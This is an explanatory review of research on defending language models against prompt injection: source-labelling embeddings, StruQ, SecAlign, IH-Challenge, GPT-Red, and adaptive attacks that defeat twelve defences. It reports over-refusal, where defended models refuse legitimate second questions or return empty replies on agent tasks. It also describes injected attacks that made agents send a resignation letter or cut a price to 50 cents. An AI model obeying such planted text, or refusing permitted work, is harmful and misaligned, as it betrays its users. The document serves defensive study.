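The first two terms reward a correct answer and valid steps. The anchor term rewards the model for keeping the claims it made in its first, undisturbed solution. The revision term rewards it for keeping a correct answer when the new evidence is bad and for correcting a wrong one when the evidence is good, so the model can't score well by ignoring everything it reads. The length term discourages padding. When the first answer was right and the new evidence is bad, a separate penalty keeps the model's word choices at key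 points close to those of its first solution.

Training on retrieved documents lowered the success rate of attacks placed in them from 65.5% to 6.1% (10 of 164 problems), while accuracy without an attack stayed around 80%. Most of the improvement came from training on the same channel the attack used, since rewarding only correct answers there brought the rate down to 21.3%. Adding the other reward terms lowered it to 13.8%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 6.1%.

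The protection partly carried over to new forms of attack. Reworded attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time, and a set written to target the training succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% on the untrained model. The attacker who wrote the second set knew about the defence but did not keep searching until something worked. Attacks also succeeded more often, about 26% of the time, in tool outputs and agent messages, which were channels the model had not trained on. For the 3B model, training on documents and tools together gave the lowest average success rate across all four channels, 13.9%.

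TRACER depends on the model having a sound answer before it reads the hostile text. That suits arithmetic, which a model can do unaided, but the drill shop's assistant may have no answer about the warranty's length until it reads the pages. The researchers also tested documents that contained both useful evidence and an attack, and the trained model abandoned a correct answer in 13.8% of cases, compared with 58.1% for the untrained one. But they trained only two sizes of one model family, mostly on maths.

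### Where reasoning goes wrong

A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers, so researchers can look for where it went wrong. In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh used this to study the *instruction hierarchy*, a trained ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. To follow it, the model must notice the relevant instructions, decide which one takes priority, and then write a reply that follows that decision. Kariyappa and Suh assigned each failure to the first of these steps that went wrong.

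One study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. The models generally failed more often when there were more exchanges. On formatting rules, Qwen mostly noticed both instructions and picked the wrong one when there were no exchanges in between, but it increasingly overlooked the system message as the conversation grew. Claude's failures on safety rules mostly came at the last step, when it wrote its answer. In one such case, the system message forbade revealing a secret code, and the user asked for the system's instructions in the form of a program. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but then included it in the program.

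Models sometimes overlook instructions that they are able to find. In a small test on Gemma, the system message required English and the user asked for French. The share of replies that stayed in English fell from 62% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. When the researchers asked the model only whether the two instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. Having models check their own drafts in this way cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model, though such checks helped less against attackers who revised their messages.

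*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applied the same diagnosis to nine models in October. The last step accounted for the largest share of failures in eight of them (81% in Qwen3.5-9B, for example). These counts probably overstate the problem because they include replies in which the model chose the right task but made a mistake doing it.

These findings don't fit neatly with role confusion. If a model's written reasoning identifies the right source and the right ranking, but its reply still breaks the rule, confusion about who was speaking doesn't explain the failure. Models may both confuse roles and fail to apply rankings they have identified correctly. However, the diagnosed cases involved conflicts between developer and user instructions, and neither study traced failures involving a planted sentence in a retrieved page. The written reasoning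 may also omit part of what led to the reply.

### Building the source into the model

A developer can change the model so that each token's embedding indicates where the token came from. The application already keeps track of which text is the developer's and which came from a search, and it can pass that label to the model separately from the words. Because the label isn't part of the text, an attacker can't forge it by typing a fake marker into a page.

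Wu and colleagues did this with a *segment vector*. Each token gets a number h for its source: 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. A small table holds one learned list of numbers for each source, and the model adds it to the token's usual embedding:

e = E_token[x] + E_segment[h].

The model learns four vectors during ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that "recommend" in a web page enters the model as different numbers from "recommend" in a system message. In tests on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, this raised average robust accuracy against planted instructions by up to 15.75 percentage points. Robust accuracy is the share of attacks that failed to make the model print a set word. The attacks were handwritten and fixed, so the attacker could not adapt.

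Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found much less benefit from segment vectors. Across six open models trained without attacks, the vectors lowered average attack success by at most two points on each of four sets of planted instructions. With segment vectors, classifiers could separate instructions from data perfectly at the model's first layer, but in later layers they did no better than with ordinary markers.

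ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation preserves the embedding's length and the relations between data tokens, adds no learned parameters, and moves data to a different part of the space from instructions. The developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks so that it learns to use the difference.

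ASIDE raised SEP separation scores by 12 to 44 points over models with markers, with little loss of utility in most cases. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions unrotated embeddings in an otherwise identical run, and the model followed them almost twice as often. On one set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the effect varied greatly between models. The rate fell from 47% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Llama-2-7B. These attacks were also fixed, so they don't show how often an attacker who knew about the rotation could succeed.

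A year before their diagnosis of reasoning models, Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, tried to stop the label from fading by supplying it again at every layer. For token i at layer j, the model adds a learned vector for the token's privilege level k:

x′_ij = x_ij + S_j[k_i].

Each layer has its own table S_j, so it can learn the form of the signal that works best there. For an 8-billion-parameter model with three levels, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

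They also let the attacker adapt by using a *gradient attack*, which uses the model's internal values to work out which changes to a text will make the desired reply more likely. The attacker adjusted 100 tokens, over 50 rounds for models with supervised training and 200 for models with preference training. The table gives the percentage of 208 test cases in which the attack succeeded. All the models in the table had also been trained on examples containing planted instructions.

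| Model | Training | Markers only | Segment vector at input | Vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Preference | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

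Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against each of these models, but the gradient attack revealed large differences among them. Models given the signal at every layer did best in all six comparisons. However, the attacker was only trying to elicit a set phrase in a single exchange, and had a limited number of rounds. Kariyappa and Suh offer no guarantee against a stronger search.

Liu, Lin and Dong (2025), in *DRIP*, aim to remove the commanding force of a planted sentence while keeping its meaning. Their model changes each data token's embedding e to

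e′ = e + eW + b,

where W and b are learned. The size and direction of the shift therefore depend on the word, whereas a segment vector is the same for every word from a given source. DRIP also gives the real instruction a direct route to the reply. Before choosing each next token, the model combines its current internal state with its state at the end of the trusted instruction, in the simplest version by averaging the two. Text that comes later in the context then has less chance to drown out the task.

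The researchers trained the model on examples in which the same sort of sentence was sometimes the real task and sometimes planted text. The preferred reply applies the real task to all the data, so if the task is translation, the model should translate the planted sentence too. This addresses the gap in SEP's scoring, which gives as much credit for skipping the planted sentence as for processing it.

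Liu and colleagues tested DRIP on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-7B, assuming an attacker who knows the model's weights and defences. They report that adaptive attacks succeeded 66% less often against DRIP than against earlier defences, including segment vectors and the training methods StruQ and SecAlign, though some attacks still worked.

All four designs depend on the application labelling the text correctly. A retrieved page is easy to label, but the companies that put hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons get their words into the user's own message, where they would be labelled as trusted. Even a correct label isn't always enough. If the drill shop's customer asks the assistant to follow a repair guide, the model has to act on steps from a page and still notice if one of them has nothing to do with the drill.

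## How are models trained to ignore planted instructions?

A source label can mark which sentences came from a web page, but the model must still learn how to respond when one of them is an instruction. Developers teach this in post-training by building contexts in which trusted and untrusted text contain different instructions, and training the model towards replies that follow the trusted ones. The methods published since 2024 differ mainly in how they score replies and in whether the attacks change as the model improves.

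### Answering as if the order were absent

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between system and user.

A lower-ranking instruction is often harmless. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction *aligned*. A *misaligned* instruction either opposes the higher-ranking ones or is unrelated to them, as when the customer asks the assistant to explain a physics equation.

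They generated separate training examples for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to reply as though it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. Where no such reply made sense, they trained it to refuse.

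Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule for web pages, counting every instruction found while browsing as misaligned. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions that would mislead the first. They then inserted these instructions into the search results of existing browsing examples and kept the original answer as the target. In the drill shop example, the target reply is that the warranty lasts two years, whether or not the page contains the hidden sentence about a rival.

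The researchers applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version that had only the ordinary training. Resistance improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved, by up to 34%, on kinds of attack left out of the training, including instructions planted in the output of tools other than a browser. The model still followed harmless lower-ranking instructions nearly as often as the comparison version on most tests. It did worse on two tests built to catch over-refusal, which used innocent questions about its system message and innocent requests written to look like attacks. The researchers expected little effect on ordinary use.

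The browsing rule would also stop the drill shop's assistant from following a repair guide, and Wallace and colleagues listed the rule as something to refine.

### A separate channel for data

Two months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had described a version with only two ranks, the prompt and the data. The idea came from older security failures. Telephone networks once carried their control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, and one man used a toy whistle to imitate the tones and call for free. The telephone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, and Chen and colleagues wanted to do the same for language models.

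The first part of StruQ is an ordinary program that assembles the context. It marks the start of the prompt and the start of the data with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating until none remain, so an attacker can't end the data section early by typing a marker into a web page.

The second part is supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues took a public collection of instructions with good replies and left half of the examples unchanged, so that the model would stay useful. To the data in another quarter, they added an instruction copied from some other example. In the last quarter, they added a fake reply followed by a new instruction, which gives the impression that the model has finished its first task and received a second. (Examples without any data stayed as they were.) The target was always the reply to the real prompt, so the loss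 on an attacked example is

L = −log p(y_w | x),

where x is the context with the planted instruction in it and y_w is the good reply.

On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, including a fake reply with exactly the right markers that had succeeded 96% of the time. The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed. A judge model preferred the defended Llama to a reference model in 67.6% of comparisons, compared with 67.2% without the defence, and for Mistral the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. Gradient attacks still succeeded in more than half of cases.

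### Training on pairs of replies

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed that weakness to StruQ's loss, which makes one good reply more likely but has no term for the bad reply, the one the attacker wants. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L replies of length L, so raising the probability of one good reply has little effect on the probability of the bad one. SecAlign therefore presents both replies and trains the model to prefer the good one.

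The simplest way to do this would be to add log p(y_l | x) to StruQ's loss, where y_l is the bad reply, so that the loss falls as the bad reply becomes less likely. But models trained like this tend to overfit and write incoherent text. SecAlign instead uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common form of preference training, with the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

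Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives reply y in context x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability given by a copy of the model frozen before this training began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1. The constant β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how far the model must move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount.

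We can turn the drill shop example into a preference pair. The context x has the customer's warranty question in the trusted channel and the page with the hidden sentence about a rival shop in the data channel. The preferred reply y_w is "The warranty lasts two years." The rejected reply y_l recommends the rival shop.

When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one a thousand times less likely. The difference between the logarithms is now about 7.6, multiplying by β gives 0.76, and the loss falls to about 0.38. Since only the difference matters, the loss could also fall if the good reply became less likely, as long as the bad reply's probability fell by a larger factor. In SecAlign's tests on Llama-7B,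 however, the good replies kept their probability, while the average log probability of the bad replies fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

Like StruQ, SecAlign takes its planted instructions from other examples in the collection, so they don't suit the page as well as the sentence about the rival shop. For example, a request to write a short program might have a question about dinosaurs added to the end of its data. The collection already has a good answer to the dinosaur question, and this becomes y_l. Nobody has to write attacks or judge replies, so the training takes much less work than using the same method to teach a model to be polite or ethical.

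Chen and colleagues compared the two defences on two chat models, using handwritten attacks and three kinds of automated search for effective attacks. The best automated attack succeeded 27% of the time against Mistral-7B with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 45% and 8%. SecAlign was trained only on simple planted instructions, so this was a large improvement on attacks it had not seen. But all the attacks had the same easily recognised goal of making the reply begin with a set word.

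### A shortcut that disabled agents

Those tests measured usefulness with general questions. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it as an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as reading files and making payments. The model completed 59.8% of the tasks before the defence and 6.2% after it.

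The defended model failed mainly because of where SecAlign put the planted instructions in training. They were always at the end of the data, which was also the end of the context, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, whether or not it came from a trusted source. This rule gave the right answers in training, but in AgentDojo the system message comes first and the user's request comes last. When the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

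Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also uses the undefended model to write both replies. The model answers the real request with the clean data to produce y_w, and answers the planted instruction on its own to produce y_l. It doesn't have to be secure to do this, because the request and the planted instruction are never in the same prompt. SecAlign took its replies from a public collection written by an older model, so training partly taught the model to imitate that older model's style.

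The model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks with both changes and 15.5% with either one alone. The higher figure is far above the undefended model's, but the gain seems specific to Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to restart tool calls in a loop or make none. The three other models in the AgentDojo comparison lost one or two percentage points. For the 70B model, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another set of tool-using tasks. These were fixed attacks, and in both benchmarks the application repeated the user's request after the tool output, which helps any model stay on task.

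GPT-5's replies were better written than the model's own but made worse training material. After training on pairs that GPT-5 wrote, the model completed only 57.7% of the AgentDojo tasks. It also followed 36.2% of the planted instructions in SEP, the benchmark that uses witness words, compared with 4.0% after training on pairs it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues think that training on replies in the model's own style changes how it responds to planted instructions and little else.

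SEP gives full credit to a model that skips commands, so Chen and colleagues also asked models to paraphrase imperative sentences, which requires working on a command without obeying it. The defended model paraphrased correctly 78.9% of the time and the undefended model 19.8%. At least on this task, the training taught the model to treat commands as text.

The developer can also adjust the strength of the defence afterwards. The training leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it, so that the model uses

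W + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are the learned matrices, r is their rank, and α is a number that the developer chooses. Lowering α moves the model back towards its undefended state. In tests on the 70B model, raising it reduced the average success rate of attacks steadily, with only a small loss of usefulness.

The whole process used 19,157 preference pairs and took seven hours on eight processors, so a university group could run it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stop an attacker who can adapt. A 2026 successor, SecOPD, is meant to address that problem.

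### Simple tasks and a moving attacker

SecAlign and its successor train models on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, published in March 2026, announced a method in which the attacks change with the model. It describes three ways in which reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the instructions are too complicated, even though it correctly identified whose instructions took priority. If a second model grades the first, it may misjudge subtle conflicts, and the first model then learns from those mistakes. A model can also earn rewards through a shortcut, most often by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

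Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, designed a set of training tasks to avoid all three. They begin by defining the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and let C_i be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the system message. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they do not.

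Each rank narrows the choice of replies, unless that would leave none, in which case the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

Taken literally, this rule would not protect the drill shop. A reply can give the two-year term and also recommend the rival, so the planted sentence doesn't conflict with the customer's question, and the rule would permit only replies that mention the rival. The shop's developer could prevent this with a standing instruction never to recommend other shops, but no developer can foresee everything a page might ask for. The older browsing rule, which gives instructions in web pages no authority, works better in this case but worse for the repair guide.

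Each task in IH-Challenge has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python script that checks the reply. The instruction is easy to follow when nobody interferes. It might require the word "kiwi", valid JSON (a standard data format), or silence about a PIN, and some tasks combine up to six such requirements. Because the requirement comes only from the high-ranking message, the script stays valid whatever an attacker writes in the slot. A language model drafted the tasks and scripts, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks whose scripts sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand.

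One group of tasks discourages refusals by including harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and say that it is not confidential. The model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

During training, an attacking model without safety training fills the slot with a message. It tests the message on the current version of the defending model and revises it based on whether the script passed the reply, up to a fixed number of tries. The defending model then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes replies like those that passed more likely. The attacker does not learn, but its messages get harder to resist because they have to work on a defending model that is improving.

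Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and included a small set of ordinary tasks to preserve its other abilities. The table compares the model before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness to planted instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
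| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The fall in unsafe behaviour is the most surprising result, because the training contained no tasks about dangerous material. Guo and colleagues suggest that a harmful request from a user conflicts with the safety policy in the system message, so a model that follows the ranking better also follows the policy better. Helpfulness on the same conversations barely changed.

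The results on planted instructions are harder to interpret. A perfect score on OpenAI's internal test is a large improvement, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on the public benchmark was only three points. Robustness did not improve in one test of conflicts between system and developer messages, where it stayed at 0.86.

Chat win rate and preference score fell slightly, but these two measures come closest to what an ordinary user would notice. A script that looks for a word or a PIN can't reward tone or good judgement, so the training depended on the small set of ordinary tasks to maintain both.

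Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the tasks that penalize refusals. The resulting model was worse overall, despite slightly higher average robustness (0.957 against 0.941). Its score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

### What developers say they do

Companies describe their production training in less detail than researchers describe their experiments, but the companies give the same basic account of collecting attacks that work and training the next model on them.

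OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to resign from the user's job. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains updated agents on the attacks that currently succeed, and by December 2025 it had released one such update to all Atlas users.

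The IH-Challenge paper left open what would happen if attacker and defender learned at the same time. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) trained both together, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Each training round starts with an ordinary task from OpenAI's existing training, such as web research or programming. The attacker, GPT-Red, may change one tool output or a few unimportant files, and can test its attack on the defender before submitting it. An automatic check rejects attacks that break these limits. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attack's goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.

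In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one. When the attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a single kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses.

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. It trained the new model on the weaker half of one set of strong attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

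Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. In November 2025, it explained that Claude encounters planted instructions in simulated web pages during training and is rewarded for identifying them and refusing to comply. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published later, describes a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library for training later models. In OpenAI's description, defenders also have to finish the user's task. This difference may be only one of wording, but it could matter, because a model rewarded just for spotting an attack could earn the reward while abandoning the task.

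Google described its work on Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues cite that paper and OpenAI's first paper on the instruction hierarchy as examples of defences that give the tool role low priority.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use defences outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming pages, so users can't tell from using the products how much of the protection comes from training.

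### Unlabelled text and bare claims

All of these methods, like the designs that build the source into the model, need the application to mark which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues state that Meta-SecAlign offers no protection when an agent must work out for itself which part of its input to follow. Developers can easily create that situation by pasting a document into the same message as the request to summarise it, so Wallace and colleagues advised them in 2024 to put the task in the system message and the document in a separate message.

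A correct label may also fail if the model treats a false claim about who is speaking as true. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes requests by chat. It ordered the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and the agent complied because made-up details presented the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

When the planted text is only a false statement, such as the ninety-day warranty, these methods cannot build a useful training pair. The page sets no second task, so there is no reply to one to use as y_l. To get y_w, Meta-SecAlign would have the undefended model answer the customer's question from the page. The model would answer "ninety days", and training would reinforce the attacker's answer. A developer who knew the true term could write "two years" as the preferred reply by hand, but would need to know the truth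 about every page in the training set, because no label distinguishes false pages from accurate ones.

The scripts in IH-Challenge check whether a reply obeys the higher-ranking instruction, and a reply of "ninety days" doesn't violate any instruction. GPT-Red's training even rules out some false statements as attacks. When the attacker replaces an image in a document, the new image must preserve the facts and figures that the user's task depends on, so that the defender can still complete the task. An attacker that changed the number on a scanned warranty card would break that rule and earn no reward.

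## Does this training hold when the attacker adapts?

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from static attacks, where the text is fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. All twelve failed, and the attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The fourteen researchers came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all use this kind of training.

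### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

In each attack, the attacker writes several candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first was a gradient attack. In the second, a language model revised its text over five rounds and was trained with reinforcement learning to favor revisions that scored well. The third was a search attack in which one language model rewrote earlier candidates and another rated the results, using up to 800 queries to the defended system. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

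For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they expected to work best. They also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. They checked successful attacks by hand because an attacker can sometimes earn a high score without beating the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. The table shows the best automated result against each defence.

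| Type of defence | Name | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

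RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to block users' requests for harmful material, so only the other ten results are relevant to planted text. The rates also come from different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences.

The results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are the most relevant to this question. With StruQ, the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase, and usually did so with text that resembled a system message. StruQ deletes copies of the real role markers from the data, but it can't remove the style of a system message, and models partly infer the source of text from its style.

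Meta-SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the fixed attack and 96% with their adaptive search. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Meta-SecAlign started from, the rates were 35% and 100%. The training therefore stopped most fixed attacks but very few adaptive ones. It also raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 to 37, but a program can send 37 queries in a few minutes. GPT-5 Mini resisted better with no added defence. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

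People did better than the search, although many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most individual attempts failed, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. In one challenge, about 0.2% of the texts that people submitted against GPT-5 Mini worked.

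A real attacker may have fewer advantages than the competitors, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who plants a page usually sees neither, but can question the drill shop's public assistant as often as the shop allows, or practise on the same model elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

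### What image classifiers had already shown

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to earlier ones in image recognition. About a decade before, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. Developers then added altered pictures to the training data, and the classifiers learned to handle those alterations but failed on new ones.

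In symbols, training on a fixed set of attacks A₀ looks for model parameters θ that make this quantity small:

average over a in A₀ of L(θ, x + a),

where x is the original input, a is the attacker's change and L is the loss. Another method, called robust optimisation, makes a different quantity small:

average over x of [ max over a in S of L(θ, x + a) ],

where S is the set of all changes the attacker is allowed to make. At each step of training, the developer searches for the change that does most damage to the *current* model, then trains the model to withstand it. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this second kind of training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change in S.

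The second formula is harder to apply to language. In image recognition, S might contain every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most some small amount. A web page has no similar limit, since an attacker can write anything in it, at any length. Nobody has a reliable way to find the maximum either. Gradients work well for pictures, but Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for text, and their best automated searches missed attacks that people found. A developer who puts an attacker inside the training loop, as OpenAI did for IH-Challenge and GPT-Red, therefore trains the model against the strongest attack its attacker can find, which may be much weaker than the strongest possible.

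### Cues that give the training attacks away

A model can also do well on a fixed set of attacks by learning what those attacks look like. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) looked for such shortcuts in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. The tests contained no attacks, so a model that could recognise attacks properly would have behaved normally.

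In the first test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. The table shows how often each model refused the first and the second question when both came from MMLU, a collection of questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | Training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
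| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

A model with this training should skip a second task in a retrieved page, but both of these questions were part of a legitimate prompt. The refusals probably come from the shortcut that disabled SecAlign's agents, which was to ignore the last instruction. Neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains a model to refuse, so the refusals seem to be a side effect of learning to answer only the first task.

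The second test used 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Llama 3 refused 7.1% of them without the training, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The increases of up to 50% reported in the study's summary come from external filters. One such filter, LakeraGuard, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with the suspicious words. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the words because the two sets contained different prompts. When Li and colleagues removed the words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%.

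Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ. The researchers also suggest that the defended models do badly on topics missing from the defence training, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The training may have made the model worse at everything difficult.

The evidence about position is the strongest of the three, and it helps explain how a defence can score well and still be weak. An attacker whose instruction fails a few times will move it or reword it. A customer who asks about the warranty and then the charger has no reason to suspect that the second question looks like an attack.

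### Feedback on every token

Li and colleagues blame the variety of the training examples, while Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, blame the feedback. The SecOPD team, which includes two of the developers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, reported a large improvement in August 2026 using training attacks almost as simple as the old ones.

Suppose the drill shop's model reads the page with the hidden sentence and replies, "The warranty lasts two years. You should also try the shop across the road." The first sentence answers the customer, but the second does what the attacker wanted. The DPO loss used by Meta-SecAlign compares a wholly good reply with a wholly bad one, so this mixed reply can't serve as either.

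Reinforcement learning does better, because the model learns from replies it actually writes, but it scores each one as a unit. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common version, the model writes several replies to the same input and a judge gives each a reward r. The advantage of a reply is

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a reply shares its advantage, so if the judge marks the mixed reply as a failure, training discourages "two years" along with the recommendation.

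SecOPD gives every token its own advantage, using a method called on-policy distillation. A student model writes the reply and a teacher model scores it token by token. Here the student and the teacher start out as the same model, and only the student changes. The developer takes a request with clean data, p_c, and makes an attacked copy, p_a, by inserting an instruction into the data. The student reads p_a and writes a reply z. The teacher reads p_c, along with the part of the reply the student has written so far, and gives the probability that it would have written each next token itself. The advantage of token z_t is

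A_t = log π_teacher(z_t | p_c, z_<t) − log π_θ(z_t | p_a, z_<t),

where z_<t means the tokens before z_t. If the original model would have been more likely to write the token after reading the clean page, the advantage is positive and training makes the token more likely. If it would have been less likely to, training makes the token less likely.

For the mixed reply, suppose the student gave the word "two" a probability of 0.70 and the teacher gives it 0.80. The advantage is log(0.80/0.70), or about 0.13, which mildly encourages the word. Now suppose the student gave the first word of the recommendation a probability of 0.60, and the teacher, whose context doesn't mention another shop, gives it 0.001. The advantage is about −6.4. Later words of the recommendation may get a smaller penalty because the teacher's context then includes the start of the sentence. The training should therefore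 act most strongly at the point where the reply goes wrong.

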